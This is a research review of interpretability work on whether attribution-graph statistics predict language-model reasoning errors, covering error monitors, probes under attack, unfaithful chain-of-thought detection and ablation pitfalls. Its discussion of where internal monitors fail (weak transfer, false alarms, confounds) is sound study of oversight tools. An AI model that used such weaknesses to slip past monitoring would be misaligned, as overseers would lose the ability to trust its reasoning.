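Removing the topology features reduced performance the least. A classifier with no information about centrality, density or paths still beat the best baseline by 14 points. The feature families overlap, so topological statistics might also predict well by themselves, but the team did not report that test. The results therefore support the claim that the statistics predict errors when combined, but they don't show that the predictive information comes from hubs or bottlenecks.

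Some topological statistics also depend on graph size. Density, for example, is the share of possible edges that exist. If 100 nodes have five outgoing edges each, 500 of 9,900 possible edges exist, a density of 5.1%. With 200 nodes and the same five outgoing edges each, the density is 2.5%.

Size in turn depends on the length of the text. The transcoders keep up to 128 active features per token in each of 32 layers, or up to 4,096 per token, so the total number of active features largely reflects the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues highlight this total as one of five statistics that clearly differ between correct and incorrect GSM8K steps. Longer problems are also harder, with the model's accuracy on arithmetic falling from 94.8% with three operators to 52.8% with ten. Part of the classifier's score could therefore come from text length alone.

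Differences in problem size probably don't explain all of CRV's lead, because CRV kept that lead in separate tests on problems with five, seven and ten operators. But steps within each group still differ in length and position in the solution. The missing control is a classifier trained only on token count, step number and graph size.

The graph may also miss the computation that produced a mistake, because by default it starts at the last token of a step and traces what the model predicts next. For the step "7 × 14 = 98", it includes the computation that selected 98 only where that computation also influences the token after the step. The team also tried graphs from the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the current one. The AUROC fell to 85.95 on arithmetic and 68.66 on Boolean problems, but on GSM8K it was 70.32, slightly higher than with the default. Much of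 the signal therefore exists before the mistake appears. The model may already have selected the wrong operation, or the classifier may be detecting situations in which mistakes are likely.

### What cheap predictors already know

Simple controls can matter a lot when hidden-state probes are used to predict errors from a model's activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that long solutions and low-confidence solutions are wrong more often. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline also included question difficulty. They could still help distinguish two answers to the same question. CRV could also compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, which would hold difficulty fixed.

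In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), an average of five probes beat a length-based rule by only 0.026 with one weighting of the training data. With another, the advantage was 0.017 and could have been due to chance.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports how much hidden states improve error detection beyond everything measurable from the output. They raised AUROC, where 1 is perfect, by between 0.0016 and 0.0596. The smallest gains came on a task where the correct label depended on whether an identifier existed in a database. For one model, using the identity of the identifier gave an AUROC of 0.98 without any hidden states. A detector can therefore have a high score but add almost nothing to what the output already provides. For CRV, the equivalent figure would be its gain over a trained classifier that already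 has the text, its length and the model's confidence.

### New tasks

A monitor is most useful for detecting failures that nobody has labelled yet. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one task works on another.

| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
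| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| None (best baseline) | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

In five of the six transfers, CRV did worse than a baseline that needed no training. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, compared with 62.55 for the baseline, even though both tasks involve arithmetic. Two scores are below 50, so in those transfers the classifier gave correct steps higher risk scores than incorrect ones more often than not.

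Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance on arithmetic and all of it on GSM8K, but the Boolean score stayed more than 10 points below the specialist's. This shows that one classifier can learn several kinds of error. It doesn't show whether the classifier would work on a fourth task, because it had seen labelled examples of every task in the test.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own structural signature of error. Differences in length, format and difficulty between the tasks could also cause poor transfer. Matching steps on these properties before training would help separate the two explanations.

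Other monitors of internal activity have had mixed results. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, reported that a neural network that takes graphs of attention between tokens as input showed promising transfer between datasets. The graphs' nodes and edges also carry activations and attention scores, so the transfer may not come from graph structure. Attacks are a harder test than a change of dataset. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) trained probes on normal tool use by three models and tested them under attack. The probes did not consistently beat simple uncertainty scores, and in one condition all the simple scores did better.

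### False alarms when errors are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the workload of a person who checks the alarms does. On Boolean problems, CRV has to flag 79% of correct steps to catch 95% of the incorrect ones. If 0.2% of 100,000 steps were incorrect, CRV would catch 190 of the 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms, or more than 400 for each error it caught.

| Task | Errors caught per 100,000 steps | False alarms | Chance that a flagged step is wrong | Chance that any step is wrong |
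|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 190 | 79,000 | 0.24% | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1,140 | 36,600 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| GSM8K | 6,270 | 74,400 | 7.8% | 6.6% |

At this setting, a flagged Boolean or GSM8K step is only about 1.2 times as likely to be wrong as any other step, so a flag is weak evidence of an error.

Catching 95% of errors is a demanding target, and a stricter threshold for flagging steps would miss more errors but raise fewer false alarms. CRV looks better on arithmetic when averaged over all thresholds, with 28.9% of flagged steps wrong, compared with about 1.2% for random flagging. On Boolean problems, the average was only 0.97%. The 79% figure is also imprecise because it depends on the two or three errors that were hardest to detect, out of about 50 in the test set.

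These error rates partly reflect how the team labelled the data. On the two synthetic tasks, they kept a step only if a language model judge and a program agreed about it, which they acknowledge probably removed ambiguous errors. The effect seems large. At the three harder Boolean levels, with 10,000 expressions each, the model's reported accuracy implies about 3,900 wrong final answers. The data contain only about 250 incorrect steps, so more than 90% of the failed solutions contribute no labelled error. In practice, errors would be more common, which would improve the ratio of caught errors to false alarms, but they would also include the ambiguous cases that the filter removed, and CRV's performance on those is unknown.

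GSM8K has the opposite problem. The model got about 319 of the 1,319 test problems wrong, but the judge marked 6.6% of 8,737 steps as errors, which is about 577, and the team kept at most one error per solution. If each problem had one solution, the judge found an error in at least 258 solutions that ended with the right answer. Some of these may be real mistakes that the model later corrected or that didn't matter. Others are probably labelling errors, which would limit how well any classifier could score.

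The amount of computation required is a further obstacle, because CRV needs a new attribution graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a research tool rather than a practical monitor.

### Two corrected calculations

The team intervened on two mistakes to test whether the graphs reveal their causes. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the classifier's ranking of statistics pointed to an unusually high activation. The team traced this to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication and set that feature to zero. The model then added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147.

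In the second, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −1 − 41 = −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it compute −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

The team chose both features for their activation and meaning, not for their degree, betweenness or any other measure of their position in the graph, so the interventions don't test whether topology matters. CRV's statistics are totals and averages over many features, so a person also had to identify a particular feature from the classifier's output.

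The first correction may be less revealing than it looks, because the feature is in the last layer, where zeroing it is similar to making the model less likely to write "Multiply". A good control would lower the probability of that word and see whether the model recovers equally well. Another would zero other features that are equally active. The team also knew the right answer in both cases, so they knew to suppress multiplication in one and boost it in the other. Two successes, with no count of failed attempts, show that such features can influence which operation the model chooses, but not that an automatic system could find and repair errors.

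### Wrong answers from the right documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Models still give wrong answers even when the documents contain the right one. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in attribution graphs from Llama-3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require combining several passages. They merged the features at each token into a single node.

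For each set of questions, Guo and colleagues compared graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. Graphs of correct answers had longer paths, higher average degree and higher density. They also had fewer groups of three nodes with no edges among them, and a lower maximum PageRank. PageRank is a centrality score that is higher for a node when high-scoring nodes point to it. The team interprets these differences as deeper and more evenly distributed use of the evidence.

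These differences may not be independent findings. In a random graph where 10% of pairs have an edge, 0.9³ or 73% of groups of three have no edges. If 15% of pairs have an edge, the share is 61%. Higher density alone would therefore make disconnected groups less common, and would tend to lengthen the longest path. Comparing each graph with random layered graphs that have the same numbers of nodes and edges would show whether size and density fully explain the differences. The paper also interprets one pattern inconsistently. It defines a "branch" as two nodes pointing to a third, but explains the higher number of branches in correct graphs as single nodes sending information to several others.

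The team then trained a neural network on the graphs and tested it on 500 held-out answers per dataset. On average, its accuracy was 11.53% higher than that of the only rival method, which was to ask the model whether its own answer was right. The team did not report a classifier based on prompt length, answer length or graph size, and did not test a network trained on one dataset on answers from another. Half of the test answers were wrong by design, so accuracy would differ where errors are rarer.

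This study tested its intervention on 667 questions, which is better evidence than CRV's two examples. Each question came with both helpful and distracting passages. In early layers, the intervention increased attention among the question's tokens by 50% and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, it increased attention between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

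The team designed this change after studying how influence flowed between the question, documents and answer in the same 667 questions. Testing it on new questions would be fairer, as would comparing it with simpler changes, such as only halving attention to the documents. The result supports the idea that the model pays too little attention to the question, but not the topological explanation, because the team did not report whether the graphs became deeper or denser, or whether any such change accounted for the improvement.

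*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a smaller study, compared path depth and other graph statistics for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images. It reports average differences, but a statistic can differ on average and still be a poor predictor. For example, if two groups follow bell curves whose averages are half a standard deviation apart, the AUROC is only 64.

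### Line numbers and code errors

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied CRV's approach to code written by Gemma-2-2B, with one graph per line. The AUROC was 79.89 for Python, 68.06 for Java and 72.21 for C++, compared with at most 59.07 for any baseline. Much of this advantage could come from the labels, because once a line violated the task's requirements, the labelling rule marked every later line as wrong too.

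If each line of a 10-line program has a 5% chance of introducing the first mistake, and every line from that mistake on is labelled wrong, then the first line is labelled wrong 5% of the time and the tenth 40% of the time. Ranking lines by number alone would give an AUROC of 68 for such a program, 71 for one with 20 lines and 75 for one with 30. He et al. found that their AUROC rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, and took this as a sign that the method becomes more reliable on complex code. Line position would also produce a rise. The classifier has indirect access to position, because later lines come with more text and so with more active features.

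Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding the steps after the first error. In the example, every remaining line would have a 5% chance of being wrong, so line number would not help predict errors.

Transfer between programming languages was also weak, with AUROC between 53 and 62, although the tasks were equivalent. The classifier trained on Java scored 59.33 on C++, almost the same as the 59.07 of a baseline that needed no training. The study includes one repaired bug, which the team fixed by zeroing a feature they again chose for its apparent meaning, "greedy matching".

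### Explanations that don't match the computation

A chain of thought can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Detecting this would be useful for safety, because people increasingly monitor models by reading their reasoning. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) retrained CRV to do this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. CRV was more accurate than a language model that only read the text on TruthfulQA (68.0% against 61.1%), but less accurate on AQuA, a set of algebra problems (63.0% against 73.7%). On the other two datasets, CRV ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte chip.

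Shen and colleagues' own method traces only the most informative tokens in each sentence, then measures how far the resulting graph differs from one built from the model's representation of the written reasoning. It reached 78.0% and 77.0% on the same two datasets. The comparison with the text-only judge is uncertain because they may have tested the two circuit methods on different examples from the other methods. On TruthfulQA, the other methods' accuracies all fit a test set of 90 examples, but the circuit methods' accuracies are whole percentages that don't. Transfer again depended on the task. It was good between some datasets, but in most transfers to or from AQuA, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell to less than half its usual value.

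Graphs can also help a person examine a failure that has already happened, which is easier than predicting one because the person knows the right answer. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why models preferred a wrong token to a right one on four standard benchmarks. They could study only 17% to 41% of failures, because they required that replacing a single token put the model back on a correct path. On three of the benchmarks, a map of which input tokens mattered revealed a pattern in most cases without a graph. On mathematics problems, many failures remained unexplained even with a graph. Their graphs combined all the activity at each token and layer into a single node, and they suggest that explaining errors in numerical reasoning may require tracing individual neurons.

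## Networks whose causes are known

If removing a hub from a language model has no effect, the graph may have been wrong, the centrality score may have been a poor choice, or the ablation may have missed something. These explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody knows in advance which nodes matter. Researchers can distinguish them in systems whose causes they already know, such as simulated networks, computer chips and transformers compiled from a program.

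### Simulated causal networks

Psychologists model the symptoms of disorders such as depression as networks, and some use centrality to suggest which symptom to treat. *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks* points out that common centrality scores come from social network research and treat nodes as interchangeable, though symptoms are not. Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, tested whether central nodes are the influential ones.

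The researchers generated networks of 10 to 50 nodes with directed causal edges and no loops. Each node's value was a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. The network layouts were random, small-world, power-law or spatial. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each combination of layout, size and density.

From 5,000 observations of each network, they estimated an undirected graph whose edges join nodes that stay correlated after accounting for all the other nodes. They scored each node in this graph by degree, summed edge weight, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, then compared the scores with two measures of the node's causal influence in the true network. The first measure adds up how much the nodes it directly affects change when it increases by one unit. The second is how much the distribution of all the nodes' values changes when its outgoing edges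 are cut. The overall result was the same for both measures.

The rank correlation between centrality and influence averaged between 0.3 and 0.5. In networks of 30 or more nodes, it fell as density rose and became negative for most scores. In most settings, choosing the most central node found the most influential one no more often than choosing at random.

Eigenvector centrality was the exception, and in larger networks it did better as density rose. The edge weights averaged 0.3 in the main simulations, and the steep improvement disappeared when they averaged zero.

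Suppose a network has three nodes, X, Y and Z, where X and Y are independent, Z = X + Y + noise, and X, Y and the noise each have a variance of 1. In the estimated graph of partial correlations, Z has an edge of 0.71 to each of the others. X and Y also share an edge of −0.5, because once Z is known, a larger X implies a smaller Y. Ignoring signs, Z's edges add up to 1.41 and those of X and Y to 1.21 each, so Z is the most central node even though it is the only one that causes nothing. The gap is wider with raw correlations, which add up to 1.15 for Z and 0.58 for each of the others.

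The simulations apply less to graphs whose edges are known causes. They are mainly a warning about graphs built from activity alone, such as Zheng and colleagues' graph of Qwen2.5. In a linear network, summing over paths, as attribution graphs do, gives each node's exact total effect if the weights keep their signs.

### Removing transistors from a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know what every part does.

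The researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting and another did not. The removals correctly identified which transistors each game needed but not what those transistors do, so a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

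Graph methods had mixed results. An earlier analysis of part of the wiring diagram sorted the transistors into types, some of which matched real roles, such as storing data. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording found that the inferred types fell far short of explaining how the chip works. They also used the activity of the chip's regions to infer which regions influence which others. They correctly found that the registers, which hold data, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for Pitfall they missed the influence in the other direction.

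"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" did not rank the chip's transistors by centrality. With a complete wiring diagram and a removal result for each transistor, someone could easily test whether degree or betweenness predicts which 1,560 transistors the chip can't work without.

### Circuits planted in transformers

Transformers can also have known circuits. The Tracr compiler turns a short program into transformer weights, so the program specifies which components matter. These weights look unlike those of trained models, so the InterpBench benchmark consists of new transformers trained to carry out the same computations with the same circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of these circuits, with 163 labelled components.

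Tan, Maynard and colleagues (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026) tested whether wiring helps locate a circuit. They trained graph neural networks, which pass information along a graph's edges, on 25 models with known circuits, then tested how well they identified the circuit's edges in 16 other such models. The selected version had a median AUROC of 0.946. A version retrained without the connections used to pass information still reached 0.926.

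Separate runs connected every component to every other, which removes any information about the real wiring. The table gives the median AUROC for five types of network.

| Network type | Real wiring | No connections | All possible connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirGraphConv | 0.944 | 0.905 | 0.940 |
| DirGCN | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
| DirSAGE | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| DirGAT | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.955 |
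| DAGformer | 0.862 | 0.889 | 0.935 |

The real wiring clearly beat both alternatives only for DirGCN. Most of the predictive information was in the activations and gradients that the networks received for each edge. But AUROC may understate the value of connections. When the selected version could choose no more edges than the true circuit contains, a median of 53% of its choices were correct, compared with 38% without connections.

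Tan and colleagues did not score degree, betweenness or any other centrality, and it seems no one has yet tested centrality on planted circuits. Such a test would need weighted edges, because every component in these models can take input from every earlier one, so a component's unweighted degree gives little information beyond its type and layer.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) provides the closest equivalent in an ordinary model. It ranked components of GPT-2 Small by how much they contribute to later ones. Members of a published circuit had a median rank of 10, compared with 22 for other components. Without the first layer, whose components tend to rank highly, the medians were 8 and 14. The paper treats causal necessity as a separate question. A published circuit is also a weaker standard than a planted one, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits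 fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency.

### The most attended primes

Attention weights are another common source of edges. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compared them with interventions in a small transformer trained on number theory, where a known formula gives some idea of the right answer.

The model classifies elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, as rank 0 or rank 1 with over 99% accuracy. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions in fractions, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The model receives 128 numbers per curve, a₁ to a₁₂₈. For most primes p, aₚ is p + 1 minus the number of solutions in arithmetic that wraps around at p. The inputs with prime indices largely determine the others.

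The model forms its answer at one extra position, so the attention from that position gives each input a weighted edge to the answer. Konda compared these weights with the effects of activation patching. For each of 200 pairs of curves, Konda replaced the model's activity at one position in the rank 1 curve with its activity from the rank 0 curve. The effect is the share of the output difference between the two curves that the replacement restored.

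| Input | Patching effect | Attention from one head |
|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | 0.034 (1st) | below 0.01 |
| a₁₃ | 0.031 (2nd) | 0.095 |
| a₁₉ | 0.022 (3rd) | 0.029 |
| a₇ | 0.018 (4th) | 0.069 |
| a₁₁ | below 0.01 (outside the top 10) | 0.101 |

The input for 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention, while the input for 11 received the most attention but had little effect. This can happen because a head multiplies each attention weight by a vector computed from the input. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 20 adds more to the head's output than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1. Other heads may also carry the information about 31. Millière and Buckner (2024) also warn against drawing strong conclusions about information flow from attention patterns in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

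The two measures disagree only in part. The input for 13 ranked second on both, and the attention result that primes matter most was correct, since seven of the ten largest effects came from prime-numbered inputs.

The patching ranking is also uncertain, because Konda reports no error bars. Several of the model's neurons closely follow the Mestre–Nagao sum, a formula that gives aₚ a weight proportional to log(p)/p. The typical size of aₚ grows with √p, so the formula implies that 11 should matter about 17% more than 31. If the model followed the formula exactly, an average over 200 pairs would have a standard error of roughly 0.015 for 11 and 0.013 for 31. In that case, the observed gap of at least 0.024 is not much larger than chance could produce. Testing more pairs would show whether 31 really ranks first.

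### How removing one unit can mislead

Even a perfectly measured ablation can give the wrong ranking. Suppose units A and B feed an output that is 1 or 0. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both units are active, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Both units start active in these two cases. In a third case, B is a backup that switches on only when A is off. The table gives the fall in output after each intervention.

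| Case | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A, hold B at its original value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR gate, B is a backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one input at a time makes both inputs of the OR gate look useless, although the output needs at least one of them. In the AND gate, each input gets credit for the full effect, and the two effects add up to twice what there is to explain. The interaction between the inputs is

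I = (effect of removing both) − (effect of removing A) − (effect of removing B)

The measure comparing joint and separate effects is +1 for the OR gates and −1 for the AND gate. The redundancy ratio in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* compares the same effects.

A graph doesn't help here, because in both ordinary gates A and B each have one edge to the output. Ablation can also mislead. If a third unit adds only 0.1 to the output of the OR gate, removing units one at a time ranks it above both A and B.

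Restoring units gives the opposite result. If both inputs are off, switching on either one is enough to turn on an OR gate but has no effect on an AND gate. A study that only removes units will therefore tend to miss redundant ones, while one that only restores them will tend to miss units that work together.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

In GPT-2 Small, 26 attention heads help the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of them, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Researchers mapped this circuit in 2023 and found backup heads that became important only once the name movers were removed.

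Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured this on 1,000 pairs of prompts in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Their outcome was how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. They removed a head by inserting its activity from a prompt with three different names, and restored it by doing the reverse.

The name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) had the largest effect of all 144 heads when restored alone (2.575), but the twelfth largest when removed alone (0.294). Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when removed, but only one of them did when restored, because their output is useful only if later heads are also working.

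Some backups behaved as expected. The effect of removing L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. L11H2 had been pushing the model towards the wrong name, but supported the right one after the name movers were removed. However, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Self-repair occurs in this circuit, but it doesn't explain every head labelled "backup".

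Removing more heads can do less damage. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit gone, the other heads push the output towards the wrong name, so removing them as well raises the score difference.

The agreement between the rankings from removal and restoration depends on the contrasting prompt. Their correlation was 0.92 when the prompt only swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15.

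Compiled transformers rarely test how well a centrality score handles interactions between components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between a component and the rest of the model in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. A centrality score could therefore do well on compiled circuits and still miss redundant heads in a trained model.

### Scoring heads in groups

The obvious remedy is to remove heads in groups, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that learns which groups are worth testing. It removes random sets of heads, and heads from the sets whose removal does the most damage become more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large and shrink, which helps to separate the heads that matter from the rest.

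The method can also hold later heads at their original values so that they cannot compensate. When the team removed the name movers and the backups in GPT-2 without doing this, the backups seemed more important than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). With other heads held at their original values, the name movers scored higher than the backups (1.16 against 0.60).

The team compared the method with others on five tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are averages over circuits of different sizes, with more weight on small circuits. "Damage" is how much of the model's performance on the task is lost when the circuit is removed, and "selective damage" subtracts the harm to other tasks.

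| Method | Damage | Selective damage | Worst selective damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Groups, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| One head at a time | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| One head at a time, estimated from gradients | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

With one setting per model, the new method barely beat removing one head at a time. The tuned results overstate its performance because the team chose the best of 24 to 76 settings for each task and measure. Starting with large sets improved the results on all three models, which suggests that joint effects matter. Holding later heads in place was less useful. Holding all eligible heads lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved the selective damage score but lowered the other two.

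The method's clearest practical advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for removing every head separately. On the two smaller models, the method was slower than removing each head.

### Joint tests for a suspected hub

Four runs of the model are enough to measure the interaction between a hub and one possible substitute: one with both intact, one without the hub, one without the substitute, and one without either. If removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, the two can at least partly replace each other. If the effect is smaller than that sum, one may depend on the other, or both may contribute to the same later step.

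A fifth run removes the hub while holding the substitute at its original value. If the damage appears, the substitute was a backup that changed in response to the hub's removal. If there is still no damage, the substitute's original value was probably already enough to prevent it. As with other ablations, the result should hold for replacement values taken from several prompts.

If any one of three units is sufficient, removing them singly or in pairs will show no effect, and only removing all three will reveal them. Testing every subset takes 8 runs for three units and 64 for six, as in Shilov and colleagues' tests of the "an" community. For larger groups, a researcher can first find a set whose removal causes damage, then restore its members one at a time, removing again any whose return undoes the damage.
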